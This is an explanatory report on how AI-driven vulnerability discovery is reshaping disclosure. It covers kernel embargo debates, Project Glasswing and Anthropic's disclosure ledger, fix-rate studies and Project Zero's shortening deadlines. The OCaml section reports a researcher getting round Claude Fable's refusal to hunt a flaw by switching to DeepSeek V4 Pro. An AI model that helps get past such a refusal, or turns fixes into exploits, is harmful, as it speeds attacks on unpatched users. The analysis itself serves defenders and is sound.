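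Some colleagues had written to him in favour of keeping embargoes. They argued that business contracts with AI companies forbid training on customers' data, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than his embargoes. They also argued that AI services are slow and expensive, so "anyone could find this" only means that anyone with enough time and money could. The first two points are good answers to the worry about training, but they don't address rediscovery, since two people can get the same result from the same model without any leak between them. The third has become less convincing, as the search that found wp2shell in July cost $25.

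Jacob Bachmeyer, another contributor, told Stanley that people should treat a flaw found by an LLM as already public. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, agreed (Tarreau, 2026). He had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier, reasoning that users stay exposed for the whole embargo to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He also thought the strength of the attacker's model mattered little, because a determined person can run a small one several times and guide it. If that is right, restricting the strongest models to selected organisations gives defenders less time than it seems to.

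Tarreau now removes unnecessary details from the message that accompanies a fix, adds the fix to the public code and issues a release. Stanley's proposal, by contrast, would publish the report before anyone had written a fix. Tarreau's approach resembles what jefftk calls the "bugs are bugs" culture of Linux, whose followers treat a security flaw like any other bug. They fix it quickly in public without drawing attention to it, trusting that few people will notice one change among thousands.

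The kernel project soon made part of this official. On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a rule that any security flaw found by AI be treated as public, and Tarreau replied that this would help the security team a lot. Tarreau added the rule to the third version of his changes to the kernel's documentation, which the documentation's maintainer had accepted by 12 May and which came with Linux 7.1. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the new text bases the rule on the security team's experience that several researchers find such flaws at the same time. The team sees every report sent to it, so its impression carries more weight than a single anecdote, but the text includes no figures.

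The rule depends on whether the finder used AI, which is an awkward test because a finder can keep quiet about it. More importantly, the rule still allows an embargo for a flaw found by hand, even though somebody else's AI may find it just as easily. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now decide by severity instead, handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public and keeping only the more serious ones private.

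Other projects were moving the same way. On 20 May, Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed the list to the kernel's rule and to a talk by the makers of three programs that run the internet's address system, who were all facing similar floods of reports. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) made a more general argument. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, had always taught that maintainers owe researchers a quick response in return for knowledge and confidentiality. Valsorda now thinks both are worth much less because attackers can ask their own models, and that the hard part is deciding which reports are real.

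Valsorda published some of the objections. Frederik Braun argued that some reports still deserve special treatment and that defenders should set a new, higher standard for them. Valsorda agreed, citing extremely severe reports and those from highly trusted sources. Avery Pennarun expected the present situation to pass, since the better tools should eventually help developers release fewer flaws. If so, rebuilding disclosure around a few unusual years would be a mistake.

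### Small projects, slow updates and visible fixes

Most objections to fixing in the open concern the time between a flaw's publication and its repair on users' machines. A project with one volunteer may need weeks to write a fix, and until then a public report mainly helps attackers. Lucas Holt, who runs the small operating-system project MidnightBSD, told Stanley that anyone who publishes a flaw should at least include a possible fix, which an AI tool could write, rather than leave the work to "a random person". Stanley agreed but said he was talking about large projects with many people to call on.

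Linux distributors need time even when a fix exists, because they have to adapt it to the older kernels their customers run, then build, test and release the packages. Solar Designer asked for a week to do this, and Qualys's experience suggests that distributors use such notice well. Ending all embargoes would put every distributor in the position most of them were in on 7 May.

The hardest objection to fixing in the open is that a public fix alerts attackers. This objection is older than AI, and opponents of embargoes have also used the same fact to support their case. In a 2022 argument about the distributors' list, a contributor signing as Jason wrote that attackers who read the records of code changes already know about a flaw once its fix is public. The embargo then delays only the announcement, and "attackers don't care about your official announcements". On this view, waiting for the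 announcement delays distributors but not attackers.

In 2022, somebody still had to read thousands of changes and recognise the important one. jefftk tested how well AI does this by giving the published IPsec fix to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-Thinking 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and asking whether it looked like a security fix. All three identified it as one. Given only the changed code, without the developers' explanation, Gemini classified it as definitely a security fix, ChatGPT as probably one and Claude as probably not. jefftk ran each test once and warns against making much of the differences. The results suggest that Tarreau's habit of trimming the explanation helps a little but will not hide a fix from someone who checks every change with several models.

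After recognising a fix, an attacker still has to build an exploit. Anand timed this step on a fix for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and had an exploit in 30 minutes with an AI model's help. The exploit could only crash a program on his own machine, and simple flaws of that kind are among the easiest to exploit, so 30 minutes is a lower limit, not a typical time.

jefftk concludes that both cultures are in trouble, because quiet fixes are easier to spot and long embargoes are more likely to meet a second finder. He favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time, and expects AI to help defenders use them. Stanley settled on something similar. He would go on reminding his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary, and to be careful with public AI services when they did use one.

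### When a rumour is enough

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described a fix that somebody had posted publicly for discussion. He would normally expect attackers to take a few days to react, which makes a release within a week or two reasonable, according to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026). This time, his website received requests testing for the same kind of mistake within about ten minutes. He concluded that automated programs were watching the project's public code.

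Madhavapeddy then asked his own AI agents to find the flaw, telling them only roughly what it was about. Claude Fable refused, but the agents succeeded after he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available".

The ten minutes are weaker evidence than the experiment. Automated scanners constantly test websites for common mistakes, so similar requests could have arrived by coincidence, and a request doesn't show that anyone broke in. The experiment doesn't depend on timing, and it applies to more than public fixes. Madhavapeddy already knew there was a flaw and roughly where, which saved his agents most of the search. Distributors' warnings, requests for a CVE number and forum posts like the one about PHP can all reveal as much. But he is an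 expert on the software and could tell when the agents were right, so a stranger with the same hint might do worse.

According to a commenter on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously and having large web-hosting networks block attacks on sites that have not yet updated. He also asked for access to the stronger models that Anthropic gives selected organisations through Project Glasswing.

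Developing fixes in private is the opposite of what Stanley and Tarreau recommend, although they and Madhavapeddy start from the same observation about AI. Stanley and Tarreau worry more about the time before a fix exists, when a second finder can attack and users have no defence, while Madhavapeddy worries more about the time between a visible fix and its release. Private development would have hidden the Dirty Frag fix from SiCk but not the flaw from Chen. It would also shut out most of the volunteers Stanley wanted to rely on, and distributors without access would first see a fix when attackers did.

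## Project Glasswing: flaws reported in bulk by AI

Madhavapeddy hoped to get stronger models through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders an AI model that finds software flaws unusually well. The programme began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic writes in *Claude Project Glasswing* that it wants to give the defenders of critical software a head start.

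The economist Mosk lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. It set aside up to $100 million to cover members' use of the model and pledged another $4 million to open-source security groups. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

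Partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, when Anthropic announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic at first limited what partners could tell outsiders about their findings, but relaxed the limits in May after lawmakers and others argued that the secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, according to Quartz (2026). In October it moved the members into the highest tier of a wider programme that other security professionals can apply to join, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

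Partners mostly search their own products and can fix what they find without telling anyone. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software maintained by other people, many of them volunteers. It has to report the flaws it finds to them, and the number of reports has itself become a problem.

### Anthropic's disclosure policy

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the rules for flaws that the company finds. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) shortened most of the periods for reports that Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027. The table gives the new periods and the older ones, which come from IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change, and Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

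| Situation | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Lower severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Maintainer is making progress and asks for more time | 14 extra days | 14 extra days |
| Maintainer does not reply | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days |
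| Full technical details after a fix | 45 days later | 30 days later |

If the deadline passes without a fix, Anthropic aims to publish anyway. It can grant another 7 days when attackers are already using the flaw and the maintainer is working on a repair, and it may also move deadlines for unusually complex repairs. IT之家 reports that Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws whose repair means changing a technical standard. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer can often turn a 30-day deadline into a 45-day one.

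Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, complained in June that Anthropic's older policy contradicted itself. Anthropic committed to publishing details at the deadline or when a fix came out, whichever was earlier, but also to waiting 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. The new policy keeps both rules but shortens the periods. Anthropic probably means that it will publish a short notice first and the full analysis later, but the policy doesn't define either.

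In the policy, Anthropic also promises that a human researcher will generally have confirmed each finding, that reports will label flaws found by AI, and that it will include a possible fix where it can. Before sending a project a large number of reports, Anthropic promises to try to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain, though this limit doesn't apply to flaws already under attack.

Anthropic made the change because the risk of rediscovery is growing, according to IT之家. AI may also help maintainers write fixes faster and so meet a shorter deadline.

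### What happened to the reports

Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings. Each entry starts as a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text of the report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check the text against it.

In July 2026, Garrity compared this ledger with VulnCheck's own records. Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings, and 126 of them had published CVE records. Attackers had used one of the 126, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let outsiders read a site's database. More than 150 findings were still unpublished after their 90-day deadline, and the ledger had not grown since its launch in May. Garrity concluded that AI's ability to find flaws had been overhyped.

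The ledger was growing again by autumn. The next table compares Garrity's June figures with the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

| Count | June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, checked first by an outside security firm | 467 | 1,862 |
| Of those, sent directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |

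The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of them and fixed 629. The findings had received 230 CVE numbers, some of which were not yet public.

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". The number of candidates it had not reported rose from about 21,400 to 32,900 over these months, because its models found them faster than it reported them. Many would fail a review, since Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspicion as a candidate. But the outside firms had confirmed more than 4,000 findings that had not gone out as reviewed reports. Some of these are duplicates or mistakes that a project won't consider worth fixing, but Anthropic acknowledges holding back real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

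Six outside firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate may not apply to the rest of the list, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious. But Cloudflare warned that the model still produced many false positives, especially in C and C++ programs, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

Claude also tends to rate too many flaws critical. The firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings in the ledger. This hardly affects the deadlines, because the firms rated most of the others high, and high and critical flaws both get 30 days.

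The firms did not independently check 63% of the reports before they went to maintainers. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. In October, Anthropic began offering these more widely through OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed AI reports to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). These projects hear of flaws sooner but have to check the reports themselves.

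Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. Some maintainers therefore probably spent time on the same flaw more than once.

According to IT之家, the announcement of 16 November also gave maintainers another 30 days to fix high and critical flaws that had passed the old deadline, and from 1 January 2027 Anthropic will publish any that remain unfixed. For findings that were overdue in July, that is more than five months after the date Anthropic had set. The delay spared users from having unfixed flaws made public, but maintainers had little reason to take the deadline seriously.

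Garrity found little sign that attackers favour flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 1,061 such flaws across Anthropic's disclosures and a separate list kept by researchers at Berkeley, and knew of attacks on 14, or 1.3%. That is close to the rate for all CVE records. However, most of the flaws were only months old, and attacks often come later.

### Why most bulk reports stay unfixed

Lbath and colleagues compared how often maintainers fix the flaws that different programmes report. Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws, and Patch the Planet is OpenAI's programme for open-source projects.

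| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–21 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automatic testing that projects build into their own work (fixed within 90 days) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, automatic testing of the Linux kernel (fixed within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
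| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI agent that reported to bounty programmes | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the table does not show that how a flaw is reported affects whether it gets fixed. The gap between Anthropic's 25% and 5% could mean that outside review makes reports more useful, or that reviewers receive the more serious flaws and maintainers fix those first. Anthropic also sent more than two thirds of its reports after June, so many maintainers had had little time to respond.

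The share for bulk reports was also low before language models arrived. syzbot did no better then, even though its reports go to the Linux kernel, which has far more developers than most projects. Someone who finds a single flaw can help the maintainer fix it, but can't do that for hundreds at once.

Invalid reports used to be a larger part of the problem. Maintainers of curl confirmed about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, while the encryption project wolfSSL has since confirmed 97% of those from Anthropic's programme. When more reports are valid, maintainers spend less time checking false ones but have more flaws to fix.

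Companies have done better with their own code. Lbath and colleagues found three vendors that shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own software with AI. They conclude that AI searches seem to help most when the people running them can also fix the flaws.

### Mosk's study of the head start

To measure what access to the model changed, Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic bars companies controlled from China from all its models, so none of the Chinese firms could have joined. The data cover the six months before April 2026 and the six months from April. Mosk estimates this equation:

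log(1 + N) = α + δ + β × (Glasswing × Post) + ε

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. α is the firm's usual level, δ is anything that changed for all firms in that month, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. Glasswing × Post equals 1 for a firm with access and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' numbers grew than the Chinese firms' did. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, an increase of about 120%. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 flaws a month, so each published about 36 more a month.

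Several checks suggest the change was real. The two groups' trends did not clearly differ before access, and a test using a false launch date one year earlier found no effect. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were probably not just publishing a backlog of old reports. Their own teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32.

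But the internal finds account for only about a third of the increase. Most of the rest came from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, and many of them had not been credited in 2024. Some of the 120% may reflect publicly available AI tools, if outsiders aimed them at famous American software more than at Chinese routers. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China until May, before any of those companies could join the programme. That comparison gave an increase of about 40%, but it covers only the first two months, when the increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller.

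The firms fixed flaws reported by outsiders through the Zero Day Initiative as quickly as before, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This result covers only flaws that the firms fixed and published. Together, the 13 firms published about 470 more flaws a month, while Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Large companies may not have enough capacity to fix the flaws that outsiders can't see.

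Each month, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. After the launch, the firms published many more flaws and attackers used a smaller share of them, which Mosk attributes to the larger total. Mosk finds no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though they do rule out a doubling. Mosk also doesn't know when users installed the fixes.

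After the launch, external researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Firms without the model may therefore have benefited from it too, but they also received more reports.

### When discovery outruns repair

Repair capacity is the main variable in a mathematical model that Faghani (2026) presents in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*. It describes a company that has to repair its own systems, but the reasoning also applies to a software project. In simplified form, a backlog stays under control if:

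θ × k × λ × U < μ

U is the number of undiscovered flaws, λ is the share of them that ordinary searching finds in a month, and k is how many times faster AI makes the search. A share θ of the findings needs action, and the team can make μ repairs a month.

Suppose a project has 200 hidden flaws, people normally find 1% of them a month, and each one found needs a repair. A team that can repair five flaws a month can keep up with those two. If AI makes the search eight times faster, it turns up 16 flaws in the first month and the team leaves 11 unrepaired. The team can keep up only if the search speeds up by a factor of 2.5 or less.

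The surge would end once the search had found all 200 flaws, unless programmers kept adding new ones, in which case the work could not fall below the rate at which they add them. A temporary surge would be a reason to relax disclosure deadlines for a year or two rather than for good. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that the flaws are running out. Where they could date the code, projects reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month in the summer and autumn of 2026 as in 2025.

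Faghani also simulated 260 connected computer systems in which unrepaired flaws let an attacker spread from one to another. With searches eight times faster, doubling the repair capacity cut the risk score to 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60% left it at 0.83, and doing both cut it to 0.62. Faghani's summary stresses that limiting connections can work better than faster repair in networks with a few central hubs, but faster repair did much better in the simulation of such a network. All the data are invented, so the results apply to the model rather than to any real company.

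### Publishing too early or waiting too long

By 2 November, Anthropic had sent 4,458 reports of flaws for which it knew of no fix. If it published every report at its deadline, criminals would get a list of flaws in software that people still run. Few criminals could find these flaws themselves by searching 680 projects as thoroughly as Anthropic did. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks can increase enormously after a flaw is published.

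Others can find the flaws during the wait. Garrity noticed several entries in the ledger where a fix seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. One involved the encryption library OpenSSL, where the security firm AISLE had found the flaw and provided a fix well before Anthropic's report. A criminal who found it with similar tools would not have reported it.

A shorter deadline solves less of this than it seems to, because the deadline starts only when a flaw is reported. Nothing limits how long a finding can wait on Anthropic's list of candidates, where nobody can repair it. In June, Garrity estimated that it would take about 2.4 years to get through the list at Anthropic's pace until then. At that pace, Anthropic could meet a 30-day deadline in every case and still leave most flaws unreported for a year. Anthropic's promise to agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers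 is sensible, but it lengthens the wait before flaws are reported.

A 30-day limit may also be unrealistic for many vendors. For flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative and later fixed, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016, according to Lbath and colleagues. Vendors may have been working towards that programme's 120-day limit. Google's Chrome team has been much faster, fixing flaws from reports that credit an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, but few projects have comparable staff.

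People who favour restricted access and longer secrecy have a good argument. A fix protects users only after they install it, whereas publication helps attackers immediately. Many of the flaws had survived for a decade or more, so keeping them secret for a few more months added little risk as long as few people had a model that could find them. Restricting the model makes a longer embargo safer, and the embargo gives defenders time to use the model. Mosk's results support this for large vendors, which fixed many more flaws with no visible increase in attacks. Fixing flaws during that time also leaves fewer for attackers to find when they get a similar model.

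But the head start was short. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out in August 2026, four months after Glasswing began. In Anthropic's test, it developed complete exploits for browser engines in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues found a longer lag of about eight months across twelve security benchmarks. They conclude that restricting the strongest models delays the spread of these abilities by only months, and that defenders should assume attackers have them.

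A lead of four to eight months helps a company that can fix most of its flaws in that time, but does little for a volunteer project whose flaws are still waiting on Anthropic's list when the lead runs out. Restricting access also excluded people who could help, including independent researchers and Chinese companies such as Tenda and TOTOLINK, whose routers attackers use to build botnets. The case for secrecy weakens the longer it lasts after open models catch up, because attackers can increasingly find the flaws themselves while users remain unaware of them.

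Faster repairs would make the choice easier for both sides. Lbath and colleagues advise bounty programmes and funders to pay for reviewing and repairing flaws rather than for finding more. AI can do part of this work, and maintainers accepted 69% of the fixes that Patch the Planet submitted. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the Linux Foundation in launching Akrites, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Akrites gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team and a single disclosure process, so that small projects don't have to handle large numbers of reports alone.

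## Project Zero's schedule from 90 days to 30

On 13 November 2026, three days before Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines, Project Zero replaced its 2021 rule. It now publishes the details of a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Silvanovich calls the policy "Full X", where X is the number of days. X is 90 now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

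The main change in Project Zero's new policy is that a fix no longer moves the disclosure date. The policy drops both the 30 days that the 2021 rule gave users after a fix and the 14-day grace period for vendors. The headline of Zorz (2026), *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, highlights unfixed flaws, but Project Zero was already publishing those at its deadline.

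The new policy also drops a special rule for variants, which are flaws closely related to one that Project Zero has already reported. Project Zero used to add a variant to the original report without setting a new deadline, so the variant could become public immediately if the original already was. Vendors will presumably now get the full period for each variant, which is the only way the new policy is more lenient.

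Project Zero can still publish sooner in three cases. If attackers are already using a flaw, Google's general disclosure policy applies, with its long-standing seven-day limit. If someone else has published the details, Project Zero may publish its own immediately. It will also publish early if the vendor asks.

### One flaw, fixed on day 80

The table shows when the technical details would come out if a vendor needed 80 days from Project Zero's report to release a fix.

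| Rule | Details published | Compared with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 rule (90 + 30) | Day 110 | 30 days after |
| Full 90, from 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | 10 days after |
| Full 60, from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | 20 days before |
| Full 30, from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | 50 days before |

If the vendor still takes 80 days to fix a flaw in 2028, the 30-day deadline would leave users of this product with a published flaw and no fix for 50 days. Project Zero hopes the vendor will be faster by then.

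At first, vendors that release fixes quickly get more time before the details are published. If a vendor releases a fix on day 20, the details come out on day 90 under Full 90, whereas the 2021 rule would have released them 30 days after the fix, on day 50. Under Full 90, the current stage, vendors gain time if they release a fix before day 60. Under Full 60 the cutoff is day 30, and under Full 30 no vendor gains time.

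Silvanovich does not specify which period applies to reports that are open when X changes. If it depends on the date of the report, some flaws will become public before others that were reported earlier. A flaw reported on 15 January 2027 would become public on 15 April, while one reported on 2 February would become public on 3 April.

### More finders, faster readers, too many reports

Silvanovich's main reason is that AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster and makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw during an embargo. She considers a flaw reported today much more dangerous to users than one reported a year ago, but she gives no figures.

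Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compares two tools that Google regularly runs on the part of its Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs to see which make the software fail, and Big Sleep is built on a language model. In six months Big Sleep found 45 flaws and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. The researchers thought this figure was too low, and separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023 put the overlap at roughly 60%.

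Both numbers are far above the 5.7% annual rediscovery rate that RAND found for its collection of secret flaws. But one company aimed both tools at the same code, which strongly favours rediscovery. Even then, many flaws could be found by only one of the two tools, so an embargo still gives some protection. On the same blog, a Project Zero researcher mentions reporting a Windows flaw that 14 other people also reported. It remained after an incomplete fix for a flaw that already had a nickname, so many people knew where to look.

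The second reason concerns the 30 days after a fix. Silvanovich treats the time between a fix and the flaw's exploitation as zero, which she calls a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of attackers. If the model holds, attackers learn the flaw from the fix on the first day, and withholding the description only gives users a false sense of secrecy. The wp2shell attacks began about 90 minutes after the fix, and *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework designed to derive exploits from fixes.

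"Imperfect" is a fair word, though. The public records show no general speeding up of exploitation since 2022, and the PHP2Shell flaws stayed hard to exploit for days after they were fixed. For flaws like those, a month without a detailed write-up might still hold back less skilled attackers.

Withholding the details also hinders defenders, as Willis admitted when he introduced the delay in 2021. In the example above, defenders now get the details 20 days sooner.

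The last reason is workload. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old rule, it had to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed and whether a grace period applied. The first question alone often took several exchanges, especially for code that vendors do not ship directly to users.

It is getting harder to judge whether a flaw is fixed because some vendors now protect users without a patch, for example by temporarily switching off the affected code. Project Zero will still track whether a flaw is fixed and tell vendors if it is not, but this no longer affects the disclosure date. Project Zero and vendors can therefore automate the schedule. Project Zero can also describe how users are protected without making a judgement that penalises the vendor.

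Since starting a trial in July 2025, Project Zero has announced the vendor, product, filing date and deadline for each report within about a week of filing it. Willis intended the notices to help downstream companies that have to build a fix into their own products. Madhavapeddy's experiment with OCaml suggests that even a hint can help an attacker, but the name of a large product reveals much less than he knew, which was roughly what kind of flaw to look for.

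### What the vendors feared

Before setting the dates, Project Zero asked for comments from the vendors it sends the most reports to. Their main worry was that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Silvanovich does not name the vendors or say how many raised each objection. She accepts their main worry because she thinks secrecy still has some benefit, though that benefit is shrinking, so Project Zero is shortening the deadline in steps.

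Vendors also feared that a strict deadline would distort their priorities. A company with 50 open reports might fix the one from Project Zero first because it has a deadline, and leave a more dangerous flaw from a less insistent researcher for later. Project Zero has long acknowledged that some vendors moved its reports ahead of others. Cutting the deadline by a third and then by half gives vendors more reason to do so.

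Some pointed to the opposite danger, that a vendor who cannot meet a deadline may stop trying. A company that misses the limit by a week has a reason to hurry, but if it always misses by two months, the limit only determines when the flaw is published. Silvanovich answers both objections with the timetable, which she calls "challenging but realistic". Vendors have less than three months before the first cut and another eleven months before the second.

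The policy applies regardless of a flaw's severity. Silvanovich argues that severity determines how much a flaw harms users but doesn't affect whether attackers find it. A vendor may reasonably decide to live with a minor flaw, but that doesn't make it harder to find. Project Zero says it reports only serious flaws anyway, and accepts that vendors may treat poor reports from other people differently.

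The argument can be made stronger by comparing expected harms. Let h be the harm if attackers use the flaw, p the chance that they find it during the embargo and q the chance that they use it after publication without a fix. The expected harm is p × h from waiting and q × h from publishing, so h cancels out and the choice depends on p and q. The weakness is that attackers look harder for severe flaws, which would raise both chances by amounts nobody has measured. Severity also matters when a vendor divides its repair effort among reports, and the vendors' fear of distorted priorities is an objection to the policy's effect on that division.

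Project Zero has occasionally granted extra time for hardware, most famously for Spectre and Meltdown, the processor design flaws made public in 2018, and it says it will do so again. It still wants hardware makers to plan for sudden disclosure, because attackers may find a flaw before defenders do.

### Whether deadlines speed repair

The best-known statistical evidence on how disclosure affects patching is older than Project Zero. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the site that ran Bugtraq. It found that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

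As a hypothetical example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a fix on any day while a flaw was secret, half of such flaws would have a fix within 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would have one within 28 days. The study also found that open-source vendors responded faster than others and that all vendors responded faster to severe flaws.

This is good evidence that publicity prompts vendors to act. But the estimate covers what vendors do once a flaw is public and users are already exposed, whereas a deadline is supposed to make them act before then. The data also come from the early 2000s, when many vendors had no regular process for security fixes.

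Schoen (2022) found in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* that in 2021 vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so its length cannot explain the improvement, or why the Linux kernel's developers averaged 25 days and Microsoft 83.

The 2020 rule tested the new policy's logic more directly. It also fixed publication at day 90, and vendors did not get noticeably faster. Full 90 is nearly the same rule without the grace period, so there is little reason to expect much from it before February. Shortening the period puts a different and stronger kind of pressure on vendors, and Project Zero has not tried it before.

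The Zero Day Initiative has the longest record. Across the 1,417 advisories that Lbath and colleagues sampled, its yearly median held steady at between 96 and 119 days, against a deadline of 120. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that covers only six weeks and 28 flaws.

The median of 119 days means that about half of the fixed flaws took that long or longer, and the sample excludes flaws that were never fixed, so these figures do not establish that vendors meet the deadline, although they have been read that way. There are two possible explanations for such steady numbers. Vendors may put off the work until the deadline is near, in which case an earlier deadline would bring earlier fixes. Or repairs to these products may take three or four months, in which case a 30-day limit would mostly lead to flaws being published without fixes. Project Zero's vendors, who have 90 days,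 have been much quicker than the Zero Day Initiative's, who have 120, which favours the first explanation. But Project Zero's vendors are also different companies and on the whole richer, which may account for some of the difference.

Chrome shows how much a team's capacity to fix flaws matters. From 2020 to 2023, its team took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders. The median was 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the team now uses Gemini, the company's AI model, to find, sort and repair flaws. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to Android Authority.

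One of the best-equipped teams in the industry has handled many more flaws without slowing down, but it still needs more than 30 days for over half of the reports from outsiders. It handles reports that credit an AI system faster, in a median of 16 to 26 days. Those reports may be easier to reproduce, describe more serious flaws, or come from Google's own tools, whose findings go directly into the team's workflow.

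The evidence suggests that deadlines work best on vendors that could fix flaws sooner but don't. If a vendor is already working as fast as it can, a shorter deadline makes the details public earlier without speeding up the fix, and may make the fix worse. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Under the new policy, an incomplete fix does not delay publication of the details.

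### What a deadline cannot reach

Even when a vendor meets the 30-day limit, users still have to install the fix. Recent figures on how long that takes are scarce. One vendor's blog post, *Frontier AI Just Made the Race to Patch Vulns That Much Harder*, says that IT teams need nearly a week or longer on average to test and install critical fixes, which is faster than a year or two ago. The estimate is undated, comes from a company with a commercial interest, and covers the most urgent fixes at organisations with IT staff.

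Lbath and colleagues cite research on a much larger population, 8.4 million vulnerable machines, that found slower patching. Patching half the machines took 27 days for programs that update themselves silently and 41 days for programs that leave the update to the user. Software developers are also slow to update the outside components they build on. They accepted 65% of automated security updates, and only 3% of the updates broke anything, yet most projects kept using outdated components.

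The half-way times allow a rough estimate of how many users would still be vulnerable when Project Zero publishes. Suppose a vendor fixes a flaw on day 20 and users then install the fix at a constant rate.

| Rule | Days from fix to details | Still vulnerable, silent updates | Still vulnerable, manual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 rule | 30 | 46% | 60% |
| Full 90 | 70 | 17% | 31% |
| Full 60 | 40 | 36% | 51% |
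| Full 30 | 10 | 77% | 84% |

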